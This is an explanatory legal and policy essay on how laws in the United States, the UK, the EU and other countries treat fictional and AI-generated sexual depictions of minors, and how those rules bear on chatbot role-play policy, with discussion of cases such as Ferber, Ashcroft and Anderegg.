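# How law on fictional depictions of minors should shape AI role-play policy

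## The material, the law's terms and how AI role-play works

Fictional sexual depictions of minors are drawings, computer-made images and written texts that present an invented person under 18 as an object of sexual interest. Sexual photographs of real children are illegal almost everywhere, but countries differ on fictional depictions. Some treat a drawing, or even a story, as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), while others punish little or nothing unless the work involves a real child. This disagreement is older than artificial intelligence, but it now extends to chatbots that play characters. A user can ask such a chatbot to voice a child in a sexual scene, and the company that runs it has to decide in advance how it will respond.

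The vocabulary is unsettled too. Kuo and Raidma (2024), in *Global CSAM Legislative Overview*, compared the laws of 61 countries for INHOPE, the international network of hotlines that take public reports of such material, and found that 46 still use "child pornography" or a similar term. INHOPE prefers CSAM because "pornography" suggests consenting adults. Under either name, the target is sexualised content, which depicts a child for arousal. This differs from a survivor's memoir, a court report or a novel about the damage abuse does, which have abuse as their subject.

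### Four kinds of depiction

Photographic material is photographs or video made with a real child. Realistic computer-made material looks the same to a viewer, but software can make it either by altering a picture of a real child into a sexual one or by generating a child who never existed. Parti and Szabó (2024), in *The Legal Challenges of Realistic and AI-Driven Child Sexual Abuse Material*, call the first AI-manipulated and the second AI-generated. Witting (2020), in *Child sexual abuse in the digital era*, keeps the word "virtual" for images that a computer creates outright, because a manipulated image is always based to some extent on a real one. UK law uses the term "pseudo-photograph" for a computer-made image that appears to be a photograph. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in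 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026).

Drawn material covers comics, cartoons, paintings and computer graphics that nobody would mistake for a photograph. Written material covers stories, letters and messages. It also covers ordinary chatbot role-play, because the user receives text.

A law can attach to several different acts in relation to any of these. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, whose text the Council of the EU has published, lists them in its Article 14. Producing, distributing and otherwise making the material available come first, then soliciting, procuring or accessing it, then possessing or controlling a stored copy. States may also make financing a separate offence. (The General Assembly adopted the treaty on 24 December 2024, and it takes effect once forty states have ratified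 it, as C-Fam's *The New UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens the Door to Child Pornography*, a hostile commentary, records.)

Countries have not always punished all of these acts. An earlier UN protocol, adopted in 2000, requires states to punish possession only "for the above purposes". Witting argues that those words do not cover a person who downloads material for private use, though nearly everyone now agrees that such possession should be a crime. The law still distinguishes between these acts for drawings. Kuo and Raidma report that in Sweden it is an offence to distribute or display a highly realistic drawing, but not to draw one and keep it.

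### Three questions about the child

People who argue about this material often treat three separate questions as one: whether anyone used a real child to make it, whether anyone can recognise a real child in it, and whether the work presents its character as a child.

The answers to these questions can differ for the same work. A film in which an adult actor plays a schoolgirl and a cartoon of an invented child both present a child without using or identifying a real one. A photograph of a 17-year-old who looks 25 uses a real minor but doesn't appear to show one. A written fantasy about a neighbour's named daughter involves no child in its making, but she is recognisable in it, and she or her classmates may one day read it.

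Legal systems weigh the three very differently. Kuo and Raidma list sexually explicit material showing a real minor who looks adult as illegal in all 61 countries, seven of them with conditions. They list material showing an adult who appears to be a minor as illegal in 27. INTERPOL's "Baseline" standard, meant to isolate material that any country would treat as illegal, includes only images of real, prepubescent children. United States child pornography law also depends largely on whether a real child is involved.

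Article 14 of the cybercrime treaty lets each government decide whether the offence covers invented children and written material. States must cover visual material and may add written or audio content. They may then limit the offence to depictions of "an existing person" or to visual depictions. On its face, the first limit excludes invented children in every medium, though a state that has chosen to cover writing could still punish a text about a real child. The second limit excludes all writing but still covers drawings of invented children. A written chatbot scene about an invented minor falls outside the offence under either limit.

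In role-play, usually only the third question remains, because no child was recorded and the character isn't based on a real person. That changes when a user gives the character the name and habits of a child they know. Suzanne Ost, a legal scholar whom Witting cites on computer-created images, argued that a fabricated picture showing the fictional abuse of a real child can harm that child directly. Her reasoning doesn't obviously depend on the material being a picture, so it may also apply to role-play.

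### How role-play with a language model works

A language model is a program that estimates what is likely to come next in a sequence of text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes it formally as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), where each w is a token (a word or piece of a word). The system draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. It repeats this step several hundred times to produce a three-paragraph reply.

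To turn this into a conversation, a developer places text ahead of anything the user types. This text, which the user does not normally see, sets the scene and describes the part the model is to play. The provider, the company that runs the model, may supply some of these instructions. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that the company's Claude apps receive a set at the start of every conversation. A business that builds a product on a provider's model may add more. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call such businesses "operators" and the people who type into the finished product "users". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar chain of command that runs through OpenAI, developers and users.

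Either the operator or the user can set the persona, meaning the character's name, age, history and manner of speech, and one sentence is enough to do it. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a user who tells the model that it is now a British nobleman, and notes that a character set up this way tends to be unstable. Beginning in 2023 with systems such as Character-LLM, developers have trained characters into models directly so that the personality holds over a long exchange.

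The user then writes a line, the software adds it to the text so far, and the model continues that text in the character's voice. The reply stays in the text too, so what both sides write shapes what follows. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to improvised theatre, because the model has no script. The opening description is brief, and the conversation extends or overwrites it, so a user can steer the character, deliberately or not, into a part its designers never intended.

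Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A model generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object. Likewise, unless the instructions or the dialogue have fixed a character's age, the character may have no definite age until some line supplies one, and later lines can conflict with it.

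All this normally happens on the provider's servers, which generate the text and send it to the user, although someone who runs a downloaded model at home does so without the provider's involvement. Unlike a novel, which is finished before anyone reads it, a role-play passage does not exist until the user asks for it, and the user has written perhaps half of what led up to it. The provider's system can also stop before every reply, whereas a publisher has no control over how a novel is read. One exchange can involve producing a text, soliciting it, transmitting it and storing it in a chat log, which criminal statutes treat as separate acts, and two parties each do part of this. Legislators who wrote offences for authors, sellers and collectors did not have this arrangement in mind.

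### Crimes, duties and company rules

Three kinds of rule can apply to that exchange, and people tend to call all of them "the law". Under criminal law, the state can prosecute a person for defined conduct, and a conviction can mean prison. Regulatory duties apply to a service. An authority can require the company to assess risks, remove content or answer questions, and it enforces these duties with orders and fines. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, for example, can investigate illegal online content and direct its removal under the Online Safety Act 2021. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives priority to notices from approved "trusted flaggers". Fourteen INHOPE hotlines held that status in the first quarter of 2026, and ten of them had sent more than 15,500 official notices, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Latest hotline trends evolving challenges and cooperation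 Q1 2026* (2026).

Officials can be concerned about material that the criminal law does not ban. Kuo and Raidma note that Thai law does not make fictional text about child abuse illegal, but such text may still count as harmful content.

A usage policy is a company's own rule about its product, so it may forbid things that are legal everywhere. A user who breaks it can lose their account, and the company can also train the model to refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the rules that OpenAI published for its models in February 2025. One rule told the model to comply with applicable laws. A separate rule made sexual content involving minors the only entry in a category of prohibited content, and the ban extended to reworking text the user had supplied. Because the two rules are separate, the ban applies regardless of the law where the user lives. Askell and Carlsmith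 likewise name legal constraints as only one of the considerations behind Anthropic's more specific guidelines, alongside commercial viability and reputation.

### How many countries cover each kind

The INHOPE comparison is the broadest available picture of how the criminal law treats these materials. It has no separate line for ordinary photographs of abuse. For the rest, Kuo and Raidma give these numbers of countries, out of 61:

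| Material | Illegal | Of these, with conditions | Wholly dependent on context | Not illegal | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic images of a minor | 55 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Drawings, manga, artistic work | 44 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Digitally generated material | 40 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Text | 27 | 9 | 4 | 21 | 9 |
| Fictional text | 24 | 10 | 5 | 22 | 10 |

Generally, the less a depiction resembles a photograph, the fewer countries punish it, and fictional text is punished in the fewest. But INHOPE's method makes these figures less reliable than they look. It asked its member hotlines in 49 countries to classify 18 types of content as illegal, not illegal or dependent on context. It then used public information to add 12 more states that belong to the Council of Europe's convention on child sexual abuse. The hotlines' answers reflect how people who handle complaints understand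 their country's law, and courts might not always agree. The entries for the United States and Iceland date from 2020. Forty-seven of the 61 countries are in Europe, and Canada, India and China are not included.

The word "illegal" also covers countries where fictional text is a crime only under certain conditions. The country tables in the full report, INHOPE's *Global CSAM Legislative Overview* (2024), mark such text in Nigeria as dependent on context, "if the prosecutor can make a convincing case", but the summary includes Nigeria in the 24. It also includes Portugal, where such text is a crime only in a conversation with a minor, so the law would seem not to cover an adult's role-play with a chatbot. Excluding the ten countries with conditions leaves 14, including Germany, Ireland and Italy.

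"Not illegal" needs similar care, since it can mean only that the CSAM statute does not apply. Digitally generated images of invented children are lawful in Japan on that footing, yet Kuo and Raidma add that they become illegal as obscene images if they show genitals explicitly. And a service that adds a voice may move into another category altogether. Bulgaria appears among the countries where fictional text is lawful and also among those where audio storytelling about child abuse is a crime, while Luxembourg has it the other way round. (The audio category takes in the retelling of real abuse as well as fiction, so the contrast may be less odd than it seems.)

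One provision in the survey comes close to describing role-play. The Philippines' Republic Act 11930 forbids making children "conversational subjects of sexual fantasies" on any online or digital platform. The wording does not make clear whether "children" includes fictional ones.

A company whose chatbot serves users in all these countries cannot derive its policy from such a table. If it bans sexual role-play with invented minors everywhere, it goes further than the CSAM laws of at least 22 of the 61 countries, and it needs its own reason to do so. It could adopt one of the reasons behind these laws, such as injury to the child in a photograph, the danger that fiction encourages abuse, or the view that such depictions are wrong in themselves. Which of these theories of harm should govern role-play? And can a fictional frame, the understanding that the exchange between user and model is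 part of a story, ever justify the model's part in the scene?

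## Law that requires a real child: the United States

In the United States, the government may punish sexual photographs of minors mainly because making and circulating them hurts the children they show. Making a picture of an invented minor hurts nobody, so on this reasoning the First Amendment protects it like other speech. Prosecutors can still bring cases over some fictional material, but only under the older law of obscenity, which punishes material that offends a community's standards and does not require a victim.

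The Supreme Court set out these rules in a line of cases from 1969 to 2002. In August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, applied them to AI-generated images. Lee (2026) wrote the court's opinion in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, reviewing the earlier cases before turning to the new facts. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints the whole opinion and a separate concurrence.

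### Obscenity, and an exception for the home

Obscene material falls outside the First Amendment, so legislatures may generally ban it. The Court's definition comes from *Miller v. California* (1973), and a work has to meet all three parts of it:

1. An average person, judging by the community's present standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to "prurient interest", meaning an unhealthy interest in sex.
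2. The work depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and the applicable law specifically defines that conduct.
3. The work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Juries normally apply this test. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed for a man convicted over cartoons, Hall and Carpenter (2026) point out that community standards govern the first two parts but not the third. A work of real merit should therefore be protected even in a town that finds it disgusting. Judges can also overrule a jury, as the Supreme Court did in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974). None of the three parts requires harm to anyone, and none mentions age. The second part covers works that describe sexual conduct as well as works that depict it, so a written role-play scene can in principle be obscene.

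*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) limits the government's power over obscenity in the home. Police found three reels of obscene film in Stanley's house, and Georgia convicted him of knowingly possessing them. The state claimed a right to protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity. The Court overturned the conviction, holding that the state has no business telling people what they may read or watch privately at home.

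*Stanley* rested on the right to receive information and ideas, whatever their social worth, combined with the privacy of the home. It did not make obscenity protected speech, and later cases kept the ruling narrow, so there is no matching right to buy obscene material, import it for private use or carry it across state lines. A footnote in the opinion also allows that compelling reasons might justify punishing the possession of some other kinds of material.

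### Why photographs of real children are different

The defendant in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) sold an undercover officer two sexual films of young boys. New York's highest court threw out his conviction because the state's law was not limited to obscenity and might cover medical or educational works. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that sexual material made with children is a separate category of speech that the First Amendment does not protect, even when it isn't obscene.

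The Court gave five reasons for treating this material as unprotected speech. Protecting minors from sexual exploitation is an objective "of surpassing importance". The films are a permanent record of what was done to the child, and their circulation makes the injury worse. Selling them gives people an economic motive to produce more. The value of such performances and photographs is very slight. Lastly, denying them protection was consistent with how the Court had treated other categories of speech. The arguments about the record and the motive to produce both depend on a child having been in front of the camera.

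*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to possession at home. Police found four sexual photographs of adolescents in Osborne's house, and he relied on *Stanley* in his defense. The Court called the difference between the cases "obvious" because Georgia had wanted to regulate a man's mind in *Stanley*, whereas Ohio wanted to protect victims by destroying the market that exploited them. Ohio could reasonably expect that punishing buyers and viewers would reduce production. The Court added that the photographs preserve a record of abuse, and cited evidence that offenders use such pictures to seduce other children. Only this last reason would also apply to a convincing fake, which could be used the same way.

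### The 2002 decision

Congress extended the ban to realistic fakes in the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996, which covered any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including one made wholly by computer. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

The government could not defend the Act as an obscenity law because Congress had not tried to follow the *Miller* test. The Act applied even to films with serious artistic value. The government relied instead on *Ferber*, but the Court said that *Ferber* was about how a work is produced, not what it shows, and that virtual material is "not intrinsically related" to the sexual abuse of children. *Osborne* did not support the Act either, because it also rested on concern for the victims in the pictures.

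That left four arguments about indirect harm. The first was that adults might groom children by showing them virtual images. The Court held that the government can't keep material from adults merely because children might see it. The second was that such images increase offenders' desires and encourage them to act. The Court said that a tendency to encourage crime doesn't justify a ban by itself, and that the government had shown only a "remote connection" between the images and any abuse. It left room for a future government to prove "a significantly stronger, more direct connection".

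Third, the government argued that it could not eliminate the market for real material while virtual material remained legal. The Court found this implausible. If the two were interchangeable, it reasoned, virtual images would drive real ones out of the market, because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a computer image would do. Finally, the government said that it would struggle to prove that any given image showed a real child. The Court replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

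Some of these answers are more likely to last than others. The answers on grooming and on proof state principles about speech, which hold however good the technology gets, though the downsides of holding to them may grow. The answer on the market is a prediction about how criminals behave, and it could be wrong. On encouragement, the Court said only that the government had not proved that such material leads to abuse, so research on that question bears directly on the American rule.

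The Court also left in place a separate provision of the 1996 Act on "morphing", the manipulation of photographs of real children, which the challengers had not contested. It remarked that morphed images affect real children's interests and so are closer to the images in *Ferber*. A law that requires a real child can therefore cover a picture in which a real child is recognisable, even if that child was never abused.

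### How the PROTECT Act reaches drawings

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which worked around the decision in two ways. The first stayed within child pornography law. According to Hall and Carpenter's account of the Senate report on the bill, prosecutors could make their case by showing that an image was virtually indistinguishable from one of an actual minor, but the defendant would then have a complete defence if he could show that nobody had used a real minor to make it. The committee did not expect many defendants to succeed, because it believed that wholly virtual material was "prohibitively costly" to make and would stay so for the foreseeable future.

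The other route was a new offence, section 1466A of title 18 of the United States Code, which requires obscenity instead of a real victim. It applies to "a visual depiction of any kind", including drawings, cartoons, sculptures, paintings and computer-generated pictures. The depiction must show a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, but subsection (c) states that the minor need not exist. One part of the section punishes producing, distributing or receiving such depictions, or possessing them with intent to distribute, and another punishes simple possession.

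For images that are or appear to be of a minor engaged in sexual intercourse, the section also lets prosecutors prove only the third part of the *Miller* test, that the work lacks serious value. A federal district judge in Iowa held this provision unconstitutional in *United States v. Handley* (2008), a case about a manga collection. The prosecutions that have since tested the law on cartoons and AI images used the full obscenity requirement.

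Hall and Carpenter call section 1466A a "workaround", and it is effective in practice. According to them, most judges and juries would find the vast majority of this material obscene, and the section imposes the same liability as possessing pictures of real children. But it covers only visual depictions, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's text replies, though it may apply to images the chatbot generates to illustrate a scene.

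### *United States v. Anderegg*

The Seventh Circuit's case began in October 2023, when Meta reported an Instagram user to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs for reports of suspected child abuse material. The user had apparently sent sexual images of children to a minor's account, and the images looked computer-generated. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The government alleges that he used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic images of prepubescent children, some showing sexual acts. No jury has heard the evidence, and the appeals judges had to assume that the allegations were true.

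Prosecutors brought four charges:

| Count | Alleged conduct | Position after the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Producing obscene depictions of minors | Stands |
| 2 | Distributing them | Stands |
| 3 | Transferring them to a minor under 16 | Stands |
| 4 | Possessing at least one of them | Dismissed |

Anderegg asked the trial judge to dismiss the possession count under *Stanley*. The judge did so but kept the other three counts, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 all three appeal judges voted to affirm the dismissal.

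The government conceded that the charged images don't depict an actual child and that nobody can link them to one, so *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not directly apply. It also conceded that Count 4 relied solely on Anderegg having the images in his home. That left the question of whether someone may keep at home an obscene picture of a child who doesn't exist. No Supreme Court decision had dealt with that combination, since Stanley's films were obscene but were not virtual child abuse material, and the virtual images in the 2002 case did not have to be obscene.

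The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because section 1466A requires some link to interstate commerce. Prosecutors planned to prove that the laptop had crossed state lines and that Anderegg had downloaded the software from the internet. The court considered this irrelevant because the commerce requirement serves to give Congress the power to legislate and has little to do with what makes the conduct wrong. Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults, but that decision depended on where the police found the films, not on what they showed.

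The government then argued that protecting real children was a compelling reason to override *Stanley*, as it had been in *Osborne*. It repeated its four arguments from 2002, and the court rejected them because the Supreme Court already had. The judges accepted that images indistinguishable from photographs might be more dangerous when used by a groomer than the cartoons and video games the 2002 Court had mentioned. They admitted to "some misgivings" about applying the old decision to the new technology, but only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents.

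The government also failed to prove the closer connection that the 2002 Court had asked for. The judges quoted the government's briefs from both cases side by side to show that it was repeating itself. They looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. So *Anderegg* does not establish that virtual material is harmless, and prosecutors with better evidence could ask a court to reconsider the point in a later case.

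The ruling is narrow. It holds the possession provision unconstitutional only as applied to Anderegg, so the provision remains law. It is also hard to apply to image generators. Stanley's films had been made and sold before they reached his house, but someone who runs a generator on a laptop creates and possesses an image at the same moment. If the production charge stands, Anderegg had a right to keep images he had no right to create. The trial court denied his motion to dismiss that charge, and the appeal did not concern it. *Stanley* offers even less support to a company that generates images on its own servers, because it protects an individual at home and gives nobody a right to supply him.

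Lee wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar but not Judge Pryor. In it, the two judges said they would "benefit from additional guidance" from the Supreme Court if a suitable case arose. The government had ninety days, until 23 November 2026, to seek Supreme Court review, unless it obtained an extension or asked the Seventh Circuit to rehear the case. On 10 November, Calvert (2026) argued in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* that *Anderegg* shows why the justices need to clarify the law on virtual material.

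### *United States v. Seaton*

Ten months earlier the Eighth Circuit, which covers Arkansas and six other states, had upheld Eddie Seaton's conviction over anime images that nobody could mistake for photographs. Officers searching his computer had found three of these images, which showed sexual acts between boys and an adult woman, and deleted photographic material of real children. A jury convicted him of receiving the anime images, under section 1466A, and separately of possessing the photographic material.

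In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), Seaton argued that the section could not constitutionally apply to drawings of children who don't exist. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in a few sentences. The section covers only obscene images, and the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, whether the child is real or fictional. The 2002 decision didn't help Seaton because the law it struck down had no obscenity requirement. The judges then held that a reasonable jury could find these images obscene. They said almost nothing about artistic value except that the images differ from the books and films Seaton had cited. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent.

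Seaton's conviction over three cartoons stands, while Anderegg, who allegedly had hundreds of images that look like photographs of children, has defeated his possession charge. The results differ because of what the government charged. Seaton was convicted of receiving, and *Stanley* gives nobody a right to receive obscene material through the channels of commerce. How closely a picture resembles a real child made no difference in either case. The two courts do not clearly contradict each other. The Eighth Circuit upheld the possession provision in *United States v. Buie* (2019), but that was a challenge to the provision as a whole, and the Seventh Circuit ruled only on the facts of Anderegg's case.

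Seaton asked the Supreme Court to hear his case in March 2026. His lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, argued that the section requires a real or nearly real child, that the law can't treat cartoons like photographs or AI images, and that adding the word "obscene" doesn't cure the problem. The first argument conflicts with subsection (c). The claim that a rough cartoon can't be obscene because no child was involved is hardly stronger, since obscenity has never required a victim. Their argument about punishment is more serious. If injury to children is what justifies the heavy penalties for child pornography, it's hard to see why someone who received a drawing should face the same penalties.

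In Sauer's *Waiver* (2026), the government declined to respond to the petition unless the Court asked it to. SCOTUSgate's *Recent Activity* (2026), a list of mid-April docket entries, shows the petition as pending and scheduled for the justices' 17 April conference. The request for guidance in the *Anderegg* concurrence four months later suggests that the justices had not by then agreed to hear Seaton's case.

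### State laws

States have their own criminal codes, but the constitutional limits on federal law also apply to them. *Stanley*, *Ferber* and *Osborne* were all about state laws. Under the 2002 decision, a state can't ban every sexual picture of an invented minor, but it can ban the obscene ones, as federal law does.

Texas's Senate Bill 20, in force since 1 September 2025, makes it a crime to possess or promote obscene visual material that appears to depict a child, whether the picture shows an actual child, a cartoon or AI output. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026), a report from a Texas radio station, described *Anderegg* as creating a potential constitutional test for Texas law. Seventh Circuit rulings do not bind Texas courts, but *Stanley* does, so a Texan charged only with keeping such images at home could raise the same objection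 as Anderegg, though someone charged with promoting them could not. Like the federal section, the Texas offence covers only visual material, so it would not apply to a text-only chat.

### Should the 2002 decision stand?

In 2002, Justice O'Connor, dissenting in part, warned that technology might soon make it all but impossible to enforce the ban on real material. Justice Thomas agreed with the outcome but wrote that if defendants could one day escape conviction by claiming that their pictures were computer-made, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some narrow class of lawful images. Lee wrote in a concurrence that, according to some experts, that day may have arrived.

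Synthetic images complicate enforcement because investigators may lose time looking for a child who doesn't exist, and an offender can alter a photograph of real abuse so that it looks synthetic. The concurrence quotes NCMEC's view that even images of invented children strain police resources and impede the identification of real victims. NCMEC received roughly 36.2 million reports in 2023, according to NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the association of state attorneys general, though that total covers far more than AI-generated material. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated material at this scale, and that its reasons should at least be reconsidered.

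The concurrence also raises an argument that the government had not made. Researchers found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset that developers used to train image generators. If generators learn from such images, demand for synthetic images might increase demand for real ones, which is the concern behind *Osborne*. This is the most interesting of the new arguments because it connects synthetic images to real children. But it may be too broad, since it would apply equally to any picture from a generator trained on that dataset, including pictures with no children in them. It therefore seems to support rules about training data more than rules about particular pictures. The two judges said that the record was too thin to settle the question.

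Defenders of the decision can point out that its principle never depended on the state of computer graphics. If a picture of an invented minor is lawful speech, it does not become unlawful by looking like a photograph of a real child. The Seventh Circuit quoted a 2025 opinion in which the Supreme Court said that precedents survive even dramatic changes in technology. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, written after the trial judge's ruling in the same case, offered a practical defence, arguing that existing law already gives prosecutors enough to work with. Three of the four counts had survived, including the one about sending images to a child.

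Legislatures can already ban obscene pictures of invented minors. Overruling the 2002 decision would let them also ban pictures that aren't obscene, which have the best claim to protection and include works with serious literary or artistic value. It would do little about the problem of proof, because most of the images that worry investigators would already be obscene under the *Miller* test. The obstacle in *Anderegg* was the combination of the 2002 reasoning with *Stanley*, and the justices could remove it with a narrower ruling. They could hold that difficulty of proof is a compelling reason, of the kind *Stanley*'s footnote allowed for, to punish possession of obscene images that pass for photographs. The title of Calvert's article calls for modifying an exception to obscenity law, which suggests a change of about that size.

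Congress's answer to the problem of proof, a defence for people who can show that no real minor was used, is less secure. In 2002 the Supreme Court had already expressed doubts about making a defendant prove that his speech was lawful. The defence may also be hard to use, because someone who downloaded a picture from a stranger often doesn't know how it was made. Someone who generated the picture himself can use the defence more easily if he kept a record.

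Nearly all the new arguments depend on realism, so they weaken as depictions become less photographic. Police don't try to identify a real child from an anime drawing, and a defendant can't pass off a photograph of real abuse as a chat transcript. Even if the Supreme Court accepted all of the *Anderegg* concurrence's arguments about enforcement, a written role-play scene about an invented minor would still be a crime only if a prosecutor could show that it was obscene under a statute that covers text, and would otherwise be protected speech.

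## Law that reaches drawn and computer-made images

In the United States, a picture of a wholly invented minor is a crime only if it is obscene. Most countries in INHOPE's survey go further and punish at least some of these pictures as child sexual abuse material. Their laws generally cover either pictures that could pass for photographs, which excludes cartoons, or pictures in any style that sexualise a child, which includes them. Japan's child pornography law uses neither test, and Sweden's Supreme Court has read a broad statute so narrowly that it covers few drawings.

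### Pseudo-photographs in the UK

The Protection of Children Act 1978, which applies in England and Wales, originally covered only photographs and films. By the early 1990s a computer user could turn an innocent photograph into a sexual one, and a defendant could argue that the result was not a photograph of a child. Parliament responded in 1994 by adding pseudo-photographs, which the Act defines as images that appear to be photographs, whether made with computer graphics or otherwise. If such an image gives the impression of showing a child, the law treats it as showing one, whether or not that child exists.

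The test is whether the image looks like a photograph. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000) the defendant had an item made from parts of two photographs taped together. The court held that something so obviously assembled did not appear to be a photograph, but suggested that a photocopy of it might. The Crown Prosecution Service applies much the same test to AI output in *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. It tells prosecutors to ask whether the image would look like a photograph if printed.

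An image that passes this test needs only to be indecent to be illegal, which is a lower standard than obscenity. The Act punishes making, distributing and showing such images with up to ten years in prison, and a 1988 statute punishes simple possession with up to five. Courts read "making" widely enough to include downloading an image or opening an email attachment that contains one. A user who knowingly gets a chatbot to display such a picture has probably made it, even if the software runs on the provider's servers. People charged with distributing or possessing an image can argue that they had a legitimate reason. That defence does not cover making, for which the Crown Prosecution Service describes narrower exceptions for criminal investigations, the security services and the communications regulator, Ofcom.

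The British rule avoids the problem of proof that troubled the US Congress. Prosecutors don't have to show that a real child was photographed, and proving that none was is no defence. An offender who edits a photograph of real abuse to look synthetic is still guilty of the offence. The drawback is that the same offence covers both records of a child's abuse and images that involved no child, so only the sentence can reflect the difference.

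The case of Hugh Nelson tested the boundary. Nelson, from Bolton in northern England, used software to turn photographs of real children into sexual images, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 18 years for these and other offences. In the College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, investigators explain that his images looked like cartoons and so fell short of the prosecutors' standard for a pseudo-photograph. But since 2008 the 1978 Act has also treated an image derived from a photograph as a photograph. A picture that looks like a cartoon can therefore still fall under the heavier offence if it was made from a photograph. This second rule protects real children whose photographs someone has used, and has little to do with realism.

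### "Realistic images" in European Union law

EU law sets a minimum that member states must meet in their own criminal codes. The European Union's *Directive 2011/93/EU* (2011) defines child pornography in four parts:

1. material that visually depicts a child in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct;
2. depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes;
3. the same kinds of depiction of any person who appears to be a child;
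4. "realistic images" of a child in sexually explicit conduct, or of a child's sexual organs, for primarily sexual purposes.

Only the fourth part covers invented minors. The directive doesn't define "realistic", but it defines a child as "any person below the age of 18 years". Someone could argue that a cartoon character is such a person and falls under the first part, but that would make the fourth part redundant. The better reading is that the directive lets each country decide whether to punish unrealistic drawings.

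For material within the definition, the directive requires all member states except Denmark to punish possession, knowing access, distribution, supply and production. The maximum sentence must be at least one year for possession or access, two for distribution or supply and three for production. The directive applies only to conduct "without right", which lets states create defences for medical, scientific and similar purposes.

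States may exempt pictures of a person who appears to be a child but was 18 or over. They may also exempt realistic images that someone produces and keeps solely for private use, so long as the producer used no material from the first three parts and there is no risk of dissemination.

The second European option is more coherent than the result in *Anderegg*, which protected possession but not production. A state that uses this option can exempt both, so a person doesn't commit a crime by creating something they may lawfully keep.

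It is less clear how the option applies to generative AI. If a developer trained an image generator partly on photographs of abuse, a court would have to decide whether the user had "used" those photographs to produce a new picture. The user probably wouldn't know the photographs were in the training data. A hosted service raises another difficulty, because the provider's computers generate the picture and transmit it to the user. The exemption seems to suit someone working alone on a laptop much better than someone using a commercial chatbot.

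The directive offers little justification for covering realistic images. Its preamble describes child pornography as content that "cannot be construed as the expression of an opinion" because it consists of images of child sexual abuse. That reasoning fits photographs, but applying it to a generated picture of a child who doesn't exist assumes that the picture is also an image of child sexual abuse, which critics dispute.

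### The revision of the directive

The European Commission proposed a replacement in February 2024. The governments' negotiating position, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), widens the fourth part of the definition to "realistic images, reproductions or representations". It keeps both options for member states to do less, including the one for private use.

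This draft gives the reason that the 2011 text lacked. Its preamble states that accessing abuse material, whether real or only realistic, is often the first step towards hands-on abuse. It attributes this to research but cites no study. If the claim is true, it supports covering realistic images, though the same reasoning might extend to unrealistic ones, which the draft does not clearly cover.

The phrase's scope depends on whether "realistic" applies to all three nouns or just the first. If it applies only to "images", then "representations" could include any drawing. According to the preamble, the addition is meant to keep up with deepfakes and other lifelike AI output, which favours applying "realistic" to all three. The Council also planned to explain further what the phrase includes and excludes, with reference to childlike sex dolls.

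The European Parliament's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* summarises the amendments Parliament adopted in June 2025 by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions. The amendments added "pseudophotographs" to the list and specified that the method of creation is irrelevant, with AI and deepfakes as examples. This wording also begins with "realistic images", so it leaves the same ambiguity about drawings.

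In March 2026 an EU official expected a specific offence to cover AI-generated content and deepfakes, according to Agence Europe's *Reform of CSAM directive takes shape at end of third interinstitutional negotiations*. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 22 June. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announces updated definitions, higher maximum penalties, and new offences covering abuse manuals and livestreamed performances. On 23 June, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on criminal law rules* (2026) cited the spread of AI-generated material as a reason the deal was timely.

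The deal still needed formal approval. On 4 November the EPP Group's *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire* announced that the Parliament's civil liberties committee would endorse it that day. The full Parliament and the Council must also approve it, and member states then have a period to change their own laws. For now, people in the EU remain subject to national laws based on the 2011 text.

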